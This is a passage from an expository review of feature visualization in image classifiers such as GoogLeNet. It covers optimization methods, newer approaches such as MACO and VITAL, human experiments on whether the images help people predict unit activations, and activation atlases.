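2. Back-propagation gives g, the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels.
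3. The chain rule turns this into the gradient with respect to the coefficients, which is Mᵀg.
4. A step of η Mᵀg in the coefficients changes the image by

```
Δx = η M Mᵀ g
```

Ordinary gradient ascent on pixels would change the image by ηg. The factor M Mᵀ multiplies each wave in the gradient by w_k². In photographs, the strength of a wave is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, so a pattern that repeats 50 times across the image has a w about a tenth as large as one that repeats 5 times. If both are equally strong in the gradient, the finer pattern grows about 100 times more slowly.

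In practice the difference is smaller because the 2017 recipe uses Adam, an optimizer that divides each coefficient's step by the recent size of its gradient. This roughly cancels one of the two factors of w_k, so the fine pattern grows about 10 times more slowly.

The Fourier transform removes the correlation between neighbouring positions, but red, green and blue remain correlated at each position, since most things in photographs are brighter or darker in all three. Olah and his co-authors measured this correlation in the training set and changed the colour variables to remove it. If g is the gradient and C is the matrix of colour covariances, the step now follows Cg instead of g. For example, if each colour has a variance of 1 and each pair has a correlation of 0.9, a gradient of (1, 0, 0), which would increase only red, becomes (1, 0.9, 0.9), which brightens all three colours almost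 equally. A gradient of (1, −1, 0), which would increase red and reduce green, shrinks to (0.1, −0.1, 0). Garish colours can still form, but only if the gradient points towards them for many steps.

Preconditioning does not change which images score highest. But the objective has many local peaks, and *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* explains that a change of variables alters the size of the region of starting points that leads to each peak. The preconditioned method may therefore end at a different peak from the plain one, or it may reach the same peak sooner. Olah and his co-authors found it hard to tell which happens. Plain gradient ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it was only slow. Yet with all other constraints switched off, preconditioning still seemed to reduce the fine noise. In either case, the soft shading and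 plausible colours in the published images come partly from GoogLeNet and partly from the statistics of photographs, which enter through w_k and C.

### The recipe and the images

Unless they noted otherwise, Olah and his co-authors ran 2,560 steps of Adam with a learning rate of 0.05 for each image, about five times as many steps as Øygard's code. At every step they transformed the image in this order:

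1. Pad it by 16 pixels on each side, to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees, from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop away the padding.

The appendix presents the results module by module. The images for 3a and 3b are textures. In 4a, after a pooling layer, the patterns become much more complex and include parts of objects, such as dog eyes and bookshelves. Module 4b has a channel for billiard balls and one for trees in front of sky and ground. Module 4c has channels for palm trees, wheels, houses and dogs on leashes. The appendix recommends the neuron objective for 4c because the subjects are too complex for an image that repeats them many times.

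The images become harder to interpret in the later modules. Some channels in 4d react to several unrelated things. The images for 5a are less clear but often still show specific subjects, such as candles, brass instruments and traffic lights. The appendix calls the images for 5b "mostly nonsensical collages". That module holds almost a fifth of the channels and feeds the layer that computes the class scores. Øygard could still draw recognizable classes at that layer, so the information about classes in 5b is probably spread over many channels that each mean little alone.

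The short captions in the appendix are judgements by the people who made the images. But every channel is shown, so readers can check whether the captioned examples are typical of their module.

### Several images per channel

Even a clear image may show only one of the things that activate a channel. Photographs have an advantage because a dataset search finds varied examples, which can include ones that activate the channel only moderately, whereas optimization normally produces one extreme example.

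Others had tried to add variety before 2017. Wei and colleagues clustered the activations of training images and optimized an image for each cluster. Nguyen, Yosinski and colleagues started the optimization from different photographs, with limited success, according to *Feature Visualization*. Olah and his co-authors instead optimized several images at once and added a term to the objective that rewards differences between the images.

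They took the measure of difference from style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the style of another. For each image, the code computes a Gram matrix G, which records how strongly each pair of channels i and j in the layer is active at the same positions:

```
G_(i,j) = Σ_(x,y) layer_n[x, y, i] · layer_n[x, y, j]
```

The diversity term compares the matrices of every pair of images a and b:

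```
C_diversity = − Σ_a Σ_(b≠a) (vec(G_a) · vec(G_b)) / (‖vec(G_a)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖)
```

Here vec flattens the matrix into one long vector, so each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine is 1 if the same channels are active together in the same proportions, and 0 if the two images activate entirely different channels. The sum over x and y discards position, so moving a dog's head from left to right doesn't make an image count as different. Because activations in GoogLeNet are never negative, the score for four images ranges from −12, if all are alike in this sense, to 0.

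The diversity term changed how Olah and his co-authors interpreted unit 143 in layer 4a. A single optimized image showed two eyes and only downward curves, so the unit seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. With the term added, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves. They concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur. Photographs broadly supported this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. For unit 9 in layer 5a, the diverse images included several types of ball.

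The diversity term can also introduce unrelated content, such as the eyes the article mentions. This doesn't undermine the correction for unit 143, which relies on some images having no eyes. If a unit seemed to respond to eyes only in its diverse images, however, that response would be doubtful. The differences between images can also be unnatural. A person would sort the balls for unit 9 into footballs, golf balls and tennis balls, but the diversity term doesn't.

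### Cats, foxes and cars

Unit 55 in 4e is polysemantic, meaning that it responds strongly to several unrelated things. Its diverse images show cats, foxes and cars, and it responds to the faces of both animals and to car bodies. Other channels in the same module respond to odd combinations that are easier to explain. One reacts to both satellite dishes and sombreros, and a description of their similar shape could cover both, but nobody has an equally obvious description for cats and cars.

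For someone browsing the images, a polysemantic unit is worse than an unclear one. If a unit responds to both cats and cars and the optimization happens to produce a clear picture of a cat, the viewer will naturally label it a cat unit, which is wrong whenever a car activates it. More careful optimization can't fix this, because even a perfect image of a cat would leave out the cars.

Olah and his co-authors concluded that single neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units". They suggested treating a layer's activations at one position as a point in a space with one axis per channel, which gives 832 axes for layer 4e. Each channel is then one direction in this space, and the same optimization can produce an image for any other direction. When they added a channel for black and white to one for mosaics, they got a black-and-white mosaic.

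It was unclear whether the channels' directions are more meaningful than random ones. An earlier team including Szegedy had found random directions just as meaningful, while Bau, Zhou and colleagues found the channels' directions interpretable more often. The experience of Olah and his co-authors fell between these findings, with random directions often interpretable, but less often than the channels' directions. They gave no counts and chose their examples of random directions by hand. They admitted they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", a problem that later work on superposition and sparse autoencoders addresses.

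Researchers still use the 2017 method to inspect directions. *Probing the Probes* (2025) used it to help compare two ways of finding the direction for a concept such as "boat". One way was to train a classifier on whole images, and the other was to use outlines of the objects. The images that the method produced for the classifier directions contained more background, such as water around the boats.

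### Optimized images inside the network

A convincing generated image of a cat may not activate the network the way a photograph of a cat does. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GoogLeNet. They used the 2017 method to make images for the class scores, ran the images through the network, and compared the activations in each layer with those for photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

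Through the first two thirds of the layers, the optimized images scored roughly 0, meaning that their activations resembled those for photographs of the right class no more than those for photographs of other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. A low score in the earliest layers is not very damaging, since those layers respond to colours and textures that an optimized image could get wrong while getting the object right. It is more damaging in the middle modules, where the appendix reports parts of objects. The test covered only class scores, so it doesn't show how well images for individual channels would do.

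Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well the images that most and least activate a unit can predict its response to other images. Suppose a viewer knows that a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10 and has a perfect image for each extreme. The viewer could guess 5 for any new photograph and never be wrong by more than 5. No other way of using the two images guarantees a smaller error if the viewer knows only that the unit belongs to a neural network, because another network could have the same two extremes and behave quite differently in between. This is a worst case, and trained networks may be more predictable, but any confidence in predictions from these images has to come from experiments. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the images together with real photographs to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

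### More natural images for deeper networks

The 2017 recipe gives poor results on many classifiers deeper than GoogLeNet. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied it to a vision transformer, an image classifier built on attention. They averaged the wave strengths of ten images for each of the 1,000 classes and found much more energy in the fine waves than in those of ImageNet photographs. Older networks such as VGG did not show this excess. Preconditioning only slows the growth of fine patterns, and in the newer networks they eventually appear in the images anyway.

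Their method, MACO, makes the excess impossible. A wave in an image has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its crests lie. MACO fixes all the magnitudes at their average over ImageNet photographs and optimizes only the phases:

```
x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))
φ* = argmax_φ E_τ [ a(τ(x)) ]
```

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, and E_τ is the average over random transformations τ, which are limited to cropping and added noise. MACO optimizes phase because, in experiments, people's recognition of objects depended more on phase than on magnitude. But fixing the magnitudes is a strong assumption. A picture that is striped all over has most of its energy in a few waves, and MACO has to put the average amount into all the others too, so something besides stripes will appear.

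Fel and colleagues scored images for 500 classes in three ways, and MACO beat the 2017 method on all three. Its images were closer to photographs of the class in the networks' intermediate layers. For a ResNet, a much deeper convolutional classifier, the distance was 1,248 with MACO and 1,837 with the 2017 method. The second measure, FID, compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. MACO was only slightly better on it for the same network, at 313 against 318. The clearest difference was that six other classifiers recognized the intended class in 82% to 97% of the MACO images, but in 20% to 64% of the others. MACO also did better in an experiment with 174 people.

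In one test, Fel and colleagues found that more natural-looking images activated the network less. When they removed the random crops and then the noise from MACO, the average logit rose from about 5 to 11.7, while the images became less like photographs. They add that a visualization may have to depart from natural statistics to reveal a spurious feature the network relies on.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimizes an image until its activations are distributed like those of real photographs, instead of maximizing activations. It compares the distributions for each channel in several layers. This discourages repetition, because a picture full of eyes has far more strong activations in an eye channel than a real photograph does. For units inside the network, the method also weights activations by their relevance to the unit, so that grass doesn't appear in the image for a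 beak just because birds often stand on grass.

On a ResNet with 50 layers, the classifier assigned 99.9% of the *VITAL* images to the intended class, against 29% for MACO and 21% for the 2017 method. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognized 67% of the *VITAL* images, 13% of MACO's, 7% of the 2017 method's and 69% of real photographs. *VITAL* also did best in a study with 58 people. These results measure how well an image represents its class, and *VITAL* starts from photographs of that class. Its image of a dumbbell could include an arm only because the photographs do, whereas an arm in an image made by gradient ascent is at least evidence that arms raise the dumbbell score.

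The low score for MACO is also hard to reconcile with the earlier results, in which other classifiers recognized most of its images. Görgün and colleagues used a different ResNet and smaller images, so the scores appear to depend heavily on such settings.

Other recent methods return to learned priors, now with diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise from it step by step. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts a text prompt until the image that a diffusion model makes from it activates the chosen units. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that a prompt can steer only towards things that words describe, which many internal features are not. They also argue that a single maximum is untypical of the images that activate a feature. Their own method, EnergyDPS, aims to draw samples from

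```
q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · a(x))
```

where p(x) is the diffusion model's estimate of how likely an image is and β sets how much the activation a(x) counts. With β at 0, the samples are ordinary pictures. With β at 1, raising the activation by 2 makes an image about 7.4 times as likely as before.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, after tuning each method to reach similar activations. EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, against 0.42 for MACO. Four people rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made it. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92. Matching the activations makes the comparison fairer than most. However, a high rating shows only that people saw a common theme, and the diffusion model may have supplied some of it. Zhou and colleagues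 acknowledge that their prior may favour natural-looking content and miss unnatural patterns that are important in the model.

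## Experiments on whether the images help people predict the network

Researchers based mostly in Tübingen put optimized images through a stricter test than ratings. They tested whether people who had seen images for a channel could predict how that channel would respond to new photographs. Their first experiments used GoogLeNet and the 2017 recipe, and the optimized images did worse than the researchers had expected.

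### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) gave participants a task with two possible answers. A trial in the main version went like this:

1. The screen showed nine images that strongly activate a channel on one side and nine that activate it least on the other. These were the reference images.
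2. Two new photographs, the query images, appeared in the middle. One came from the channel's strongest activations and the other from its weakest.
3. The participant picked the photograph that they thought activated the channel strongly, and gave a confidence rating from 1 to 3.
4. The screen then showed the correct answer.

The reference images were optimized images in some trials and ImageNet photographs in others, and a third set of trials had no reference images. Random guessing would get 50% right.

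Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment. It covered 45 channels: one chosen at random from each of the four branches in each module from 3a to 5b, and nine more that the researchers picked because they looked easy to interpret. The strongly activating query photographs came from the top 110 of 50,000, or about 0.2%. Borowski and colleagues made the task this easy because they wanted to measure the most that the images could help.

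Participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with optimized images and in 92 ± 2% with photographs (margins are two standard errors). Without reference images they were close to chance. If we assume that participants either know the answer or guess, a score of 82% means knowing it in 64% of trials and guessing right in another 18%, while 92% means knowing it in 84%. The optimized images therefore helped participants predict GoogLeNet, but the photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, helped more. With photographs, participants were also highly confident much more often, and they gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

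The second experiment had 23 participants, 10 of them experts, and used 80 channels from five of the modules. It varied the number of reference images and whether they included weakly activating ones.

| Experiment and reference images | Correct with optimized images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First: nine strongest and nine weakest | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second: nine strongest and nine weakest | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
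| Second: one strongest | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

The bottom row is the most relevant to published pictures, which often show a single optimized image per unit. If we again assume that participants either knew the answer or guessed, a score of 64% means they knew it in only 28% of trials. The top two rows use the same kind of display, but the score for optimized images fell by ten points between experiments, while the score for photographs hardly changed. The value of optimized images therefore seems to depend more than that of photographs on which channels and people a study includes. Expertise probably doesn't explain the drop, since experts and lay participants did about equally well in the second experiment.

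Participants did better with photographs in most modules and branches. They found 3a and 5b slightly harder than the rest with either kind of image. Surprisingly, 5b was not much harder, although the 2017 appendix calls its images mostly nonsensical collages. People can apparently match colours, textures and shapes in an image without being able to say what it depicts. Participants also did only slightly better on hand-picked channels than on random ones, so the appealing examples in publications are probably not much more informative than the average image.

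Results varied widely between channels. For one channel in 4d, four of the ten participants answered correctly with optimized images and nine with photographs. For one in 5b, the numbers were reversed. Ten answers per channel is a small sample, but it suggests that each kind of image sometimes contains information the other lacks.

Borowski and colleagues also found that the optimized images activated their channels about ten times as strongly as the selected photographs did. When they stopped the optimization as soon as the activation matched that of the photographs, the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. Recognizable content appeared only at activations far above those the photographs produced, which makes it harder to use the images to explain the network's ordinary behaviour.

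### Separating causes from correlates

The 2020 task may favour photographs, because the reference and query images come from the same dataset and share its correlations. If a channel detects dogs' eyes, the photographs that activate it most will also contain fur, noses and perhaps grass. A participant could pick the query photograph with the most fur and be right nearly every time, without learning that the eyes matter. *Feature Visualization* presents this as a reason to optimize images, because an optimized image should contain what causes the activation without what merely accompanies it.

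Borowski and colleagues replied that natural images are the right test because people mainly want to know how units behave on them. That is reasonable if the new photographs resemble the old ones, but less convincing if someone wants to predict how a unit will respond when the usual correlation fails, as in a photograph of a bird feeder with no hummingbird.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested the causal claim directly, again with GoogLeNet. The reasoning was that someone who knows what causes an activation should be able to predict what happens when part of the picture disappears. The researchers prepared each trial as follows:

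1. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit, which here means a channel averaged over all positions.
2. They covered a square of 90×90 pixels with its own average colour, and computed the activation for every possible position of the square.
3. They kept two copies of the photograph, one with the square where the activation was lowest and one with the square where it was highest.

Participants saw both copies and chose the one that activated the unit more. In the dog example, covering the eyes would lower the activation a lot and covering the fur would barely change it. Since both copies show the same dog, participants would have to know that the unit responds to eyes, not just to pictures of dogs, to tell which copy activates it more. If optimized images isolate causes better than photographs do, they should help participants more in this task.

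Each participant worked in one of five conditions:

- nine optimized images
- nine strongly activating photographs
- five photographs and four optimized images
- nine photographs blurred everywhere except at the patch that mattered most to the unit
- no reference images

Fifty crowd workers took part in each condition, and each answered questions about 18 units, two from every module. The two first authors also did all the trials to estimate how well anyone could do. Including attention checks, this came to 7,350 trials.

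Participants were right in 67 ± 4% of trials with optimized images and in 60 ± 3% with no reference images. In the other three conditions, they were right in 66% to 67% of trials. Only the condition without reference images differed significantly from the rest, so the experiment found no special advantage for optimized images over other reference images.

The 60% is roughly what people can score in this task with common sense alone. Two simple rules would each have scored about 63%: always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, or always choosing the copy in which the square hid the less varied patch of pixels, such as plain sky. People who looked at optimized images scored about four points higher than these rules.

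Optimized images may still contain causal information, because the task may not be sensitive enough to detect moderate differences. The blurred photographs pointed almost directly at the cause but did no better than the others. Even the two first authors, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points above the crowd workers. The square covers about a sixth of GoogLeNet's input, which is often too much to separate an eye from the face around it. But an experiment of this size should have revealed an advantage of, say, ten points, and the results showed no sign of one.

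Researchers who use feature visualization can also object that they seldom look at optimized images alone. The mixed condition was meant to reflect this practice, but participants scored no higher in it than with either kind of image alone. However, they spent only about 4 to 9 seconds on each trial. Combining images may help when people work more slowly, as Olah and his co-authors did when they studied the fur unit in 4a. Neither experiment measured how well people do after studying one unit for an hour.

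### Photographs that activate a unit less strongly

Both tasks drew their query photographs from those that activate a unit most strongly. Most photographs activate it far less, so people could score well without understanding its usual behaviour. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, examined this by making the 2020 task slightly harder. They kept the reference images but chose query photographs with less extreme activations. At the first step, the strong query photograph still activated the unit more than about 99% of photographs do.

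They ran this version on two networks with the ResNet-50 design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on images with captions. Scores with reference photographs dropped sharply. Scores with optimized images, already fairly low, fell close to chance. The researchers then tried harder versions, at the 95th and 85th percentiles, with reference photographs only, and accuracy kept falling.

Harder questions produce more mistakes, and the test would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its strongest activations and something unrelated at slightly weaker ones. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel checked for this and found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. They didn't repeat the test on GoogLeNet, where optimized images are more helpful to start with, so the drop there could be smaller. Still, the objection that the earlier tasks covered only strong activations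 counts against the images, because those tasks favoured them.

Geirhos and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect viewers to have trouble predicting activations away from the extremes. Besides their result on the size of prediction errors, they proved that perfect images of a unit's maximum and minimum can't guarantee success even at the easier task of telling which of the two a new image's activation is closer to. This holds for neural networks in general and for networks trained in the usual way.

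The guarantee also fails for much simpler functions. Imagine a unit that only adds up pixel brightness,

```
f(x) = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_d·x_d
```

where each brightness x_i lies between 0 and 1 and the weights w_i are all positive and add up to 10. An all-white image gives the maximum of 10 and an all-black image gives 0, whichever pixels have the large weights. Now take an image whose left half is white and whose right half is black. If nearly all the weight is on the left, the activation is close to 10, and if nearly all of it is on the right, the activation is close to 0. Someone who has seen only the white and black images cannot tell which.

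Viewers could do better if they knew in advance that the activation changes slowly as the image changes, because images near the maximum would then have to produce high activations too. The proof's limit also applies to viewers who have seen a unit's strongest and weakest photographs. Like the bound on prediction errors, the proof describes a worst case. In practice, people know a lot about photographs, and participants in the first experiment got 82% right.

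Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualizations no longer reflect its behaviour on natural images, with little or no change in accuracy. They therefore advised against relying on these images to audit a network that someone else trained. They acknowledged that such tampering may rarely be plausible, and used it mainly to show that the images can fail to reflect a network's behaviour.

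This led them to check an unaltered GoogLeNet, where optimized images of a class produced activations similar to those from photographs of that class only in the last third of the layers. Photographs of cats share parts such as paws, so they should activate some of the same units on the way to the "cat" score, and a good optimized cat should activate those units too. If it doesn't, that is evidence that the image reaches a high score by another route. Passing the check would not have proved the image trustworthy, because two images can produce similar activations for different reasons.

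This does not necessarily contradict people's success in the 2020 task. The check covered class scores, while the participants judged channels inside the modules. The two tests also measure different things. An optimized image could give a person the right idea, such as feathers, while activating the network's earlier layers very differently from the way a photograph of feathers does. It would then help people predict the output but mislead anyone trying to trace how the network arrived at it.

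### GoogLeNet and newer networks

In their 2023 study, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel mainly wanted to find out whether larger and more accurate networks are easier to interpret. They applied the easy version of the task to 767 units in nine image classifiers. GoogLeNet was the smallest, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was a version of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, with 89 million. Some of the networks had been trained on 400 million images instead of ImageNet's one million. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

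GoogLeNet was at least as easy to interpret as any other network. With photographs as reference images, scores were around 80% for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the most recent designs compared, did worse than GoogLeNet. Photographs helped more than optimized images for every network tested with both.

GoogLeNet probably had an unfair advantage with optimized images, because other researchers had developed the optimization method largely on that network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but couldn't revisit every choice. They left optimized images out for vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make them. The comparison based on photographs doesn't depend on the optimization method, and it also showed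 no gain from scale.

Training did make a difference for one network, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Its optimized images were much more helpful than those of the ordinary version, and significantly more helpful than those of every other network except GoogLeNet, although photographs were still far more helpful. This fits the view that optimized images are hard to interpret partly because they contain fine patterns that raise an activation but mean nothing to a person. A network trained to resist adversarial examples should respond to fewer of these patterns.

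Human experiments are expensive. By the researchers' estimate, testing each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Its developers had adjusted it to match human judgements of similarity. The calculation follows the steps of the original task:

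```
s(q, E) = average similarity of query q to the images in set E
Δ(q)    = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)
p       = σ( α · (Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)) )
```

E⁺ and E⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating reference images, and q⁺ and q⁻ are the two query photographs. Δ is large when a query looks more like the strong references than the weak ones. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts α times the difference between the two queries' Δ values into p, the probability of choosing correctly. This probability is 0.5 when the two Δ values are equal and about 0.88 when α times their difference is 2. The researchers set α using human answers for 5% of the units in the 2023 data, and averaged p over 20 pairs of queries to get a score for each unit.

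The automatic score had a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores for individual units. Even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82, because each human score is an average of about 30 answers and is therefore noisy. Across whole networks, the correlation was 0.98. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then used the score to make predictions about units that nobody had tested. In GoogLeNet and in a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest automatic scores and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 people to do the task. People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores, with random units in between. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because the researchers made these predictions before collecting people's answers.

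The automatic score made it possible to compare more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet ranked first. The networks' average scores lay between about 0.80 and 0.91, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. Much of the difference between networks came from their lowest-scoring units, since some networks have a group of units that score close to chance. Wider layers tended to score higher, possibly because a layer with more units needs fewer polysemantic ones. But the trend could also be due to something correlated with width, such as depth.

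GoogLeNet's reputation as an unusually interpretable network therefore has some support. The result also suggests caution about methods tried only on GoogLeNet, because they may look better there than on other networks. It does not support feature visualization, however, because the 2024 ranking used photographs as reference images. A high score means that the photographs that strongly activate a unit look alike.

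Such a likeness can be trivial. When Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel tracked a ResNet-50 through training, its units scored above chance before training began, apparently because many depended on colour. The average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined while the network's accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognize. If so, choosing networks by this score would partly favour those that had learned less.

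The score can also be used on combinations of units. A sparse autoencoder represents a layer's activations with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. The hope is that each feature has a single meaning. In an exploratory comparison, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel tested two kinds of sparse autoencoder on a vision model and found no systematic difference in score between their features and the model's original units.

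Other papers also study such features in vision models. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets three requirements for an explanation: people can understand it, test it in controlled experiments, and use it to change the model's behaviour precisely. The 2020 task mostly addresses the first requirement, and the occlusion task partly addresses the second. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes features by the photographs that activate them most, and uses a dataset of birds with labelled attributes to rely less on people's impressions. Researchers can use the labels to count how often a feature's strongest photographs share an attribute. But the labels alone don't show which attribute causes the activation, because a species' beak shape and plumage nearly always appear together.

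## Groups of channels and the connections between them

The 2017 appendix has a separate picture for each of the 5,488 channels in GoogLeNet's modules. A photograph activates many channels at once, but the appendix doesn't show which ones act together or how the channels in one module produce those in the next. Some of the same researchers worked on both problems between 2018 and 2021, mostly with GoogLeNet.

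### Displaying the activations for one photograph

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) starts with the activations for a single photograph. In module 4d these form a block of 14×14 positions by 528 channels. At any position, one can sort the channels by activation and put each channel's optimized image beside its activation. The article calls this a semantic dictionary. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, it includes images of floppy ears. The article uses images instead of words because GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear channels, and the word "ear" would not distinguish them. The channels seem to differ in the droopiness, length and surroundings of the ears.

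A semantic dictionary is useful only if people interpret its images correctly. Borowski and colleagues found that a single optimized image per channel helped people only a little, so a viewer will probably misread several of the dictionary's entries.

Another display in the article has one picture per position, or 196 pictures for layer 4d. For each picture, the optimization raises all the activations at that position together, in the proportions the photograph produced. Strong and weak activations can produce equally vivid pictures, so the article also scales each picture by the overall size of the activations at its position.

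To find out which activations mattered for the classification, the team multiplied each one by the rate at which it changes a class score. For position (x, y) and class c, with a for the activations, the attribution is

```
Σ_z a[x, y, z] · ∂S_c / ∂a[x, y, z]
```

This sum runs over the channels z and gives one score per position. Summing over the positions instead gives one score per channel. Either sum can hide contributions that cancel each other out. If one channel at a position contributes +3 to the Labrador score and another contributes −3, the position gets a score of 0 and looks irrelevant.

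GoogLeNet's max-pooling layers also made these gradients noisy, so the team spread the gradient over all the inputs to each pooling window, in proportion to their activations, and cancelled out the checkerboard patterns. The maps are easier to read as a result, but they no longer show GoogLeNet's exact gradient.

### Merging channels into groups

Even one layer has too many channels for a person to inspect for every photograph. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reduces the number by non-negative matrix factorization. The method writes the activations for 4d as a matrix A with 196 rows, one per position, and 528 columns, one per channel. It then looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to A:

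```
A ≈ W H,   with no negative entries in W or H
```

With six groups, W has 196 × 6 entries and H has 6 × 528. Each column of W is a heat map that shows where in the photograph a group is active. Each row of H is a mixture of channels, and optimization can produce an image of it. Together the two matrices have 4,344 numbers, about 4% as many as the 103,488 activations. Because no entry is negative, groups can only add to one another. The team found that this made the groups more distinct and meaningful, but less efficient at describing the activations.

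Standard versions of the method minimize the squared error, which favours large activations. An error of 10 in an activation of 100 adds 100 to the total, but leaving out an activation of 2 adds only 4. A weak channel can therefore disappear from the display even if it determines which of two classes the model chooses. The article suggests factorizing the attributions instead of the activations to explain a decision.

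Each set of groups also applies to only one photograph. A group that covers a dog's ears in one photograph has no fixed counterpart in the next, so a user cannot learn a set of groups once and reuse it.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls its interfaces speculative and says they can be trusted only if channels have fairly consistent meanings across photographs and attribution is reliable. The team considered attribution between neighbouring layers well justified because the mapping between them is close to linear. For layers further apart, they relied on their own experience that the results were consistent.

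### The activation atlas

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, wanted an overview of what a layer represents across many photographs. They built it as follows:

1. Run one million ImageNet training photographs through GoogLeNet and record all the channels' activations at one random position in each, avoiding the edges.
2. Use UMAP, a projection method, to place the million vectors on a plane so that similar vectors tend to be close together.
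3. Lay a grid over the plane and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Optimize an image for each average, and draw it larger where the cell contains more vectors.
5. Label each cell with the class whose score its activations raise most, using the same linear approximation as in 2018.

In the fourth step, the image should activate the channels in the same proportions as the cell's average v. If h is the vector of activations that the image produces, the usual objective is the dot product h · v. An image can raise this by producing very large activations in somewhat different proportions. Carter and colleagues therefore multiplied it by a power of the cosine of the angle θ between the vectors:

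```
(h · v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)^n = (h · v) · (cos θ)^n
```

For example, let v have length 1. A vector of length 2 at 60 degrees to v has a dot product of 1 with v, the same as a vector of length 1 pointing along v. With n = 1, the first vector's score drops to 0.5 and the second's stays at 1.

In the atlas for 4c, one corner has animal heads. Fur is below them, followed by legs and feet, then bare ground, sand and water. Other regions have text, people and fruit. According to the labels, cells that show only water raise the scores for "starfish", "stingray" and "hippopotamus", so GoogLeNet seems to treat water as evidence for these animals.

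In the atlas for layer 4c, sand and water appear separately, and both raise the score for "sandbar", while the atlas for layer 5b has pictures that combine them. For "fireboat", the layer 4d atlas highlights windows, cranes and water in separate places. Carter and colleagues say they cherry-picked the examples in their comparison of fireboats and streetcars, but they also published the atlases for readers to explore.

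### Predicting a misclassification

Carter and colleagues also used the atlas to look for mistakes that GoogLeNet might make. They arranged the activations for two similar classes according to which class they favoured. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture on the shark side resembled the red stitching on a baseball, and its activations also raised the score for "baseball". They concluded that GoogLeNet used the same activations for the stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale should make GoogLeNet classify the photograph as a shark.

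Pasting a small baseball into such a photograph changed the top class to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball". In a comparison of snorkellers and scuba divers, a round metallic shape on the scuba side also raised the score for "steam locomotive", apparently because it resembled an air tank. Noodles, which the atlas associated with woks more than frying pans, had less effect. This also fitted the atlas, where they were nearer the middle of the comparison.

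The team then made ten patches for each comparison and tested them on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the classification to the predicted class for about 2 in 5 photographs. This rose to about half when the team chose the best corner and size for each photograph, partly because that allowed more attempts.

A success rate of 40% is impressive for predicting one particular wrong answer out of 999, but it is too low to rely on the atlas to predict what will happen to a given photograph. Carter and colleagues also compared their patches with patches of random noise, to check that the patches weren't working simply by covering up the whale. A patch showing another object, such as a teapot, would have been a stricter control, because it could show whether the effect needed a baseball or just a distinct foreign object.

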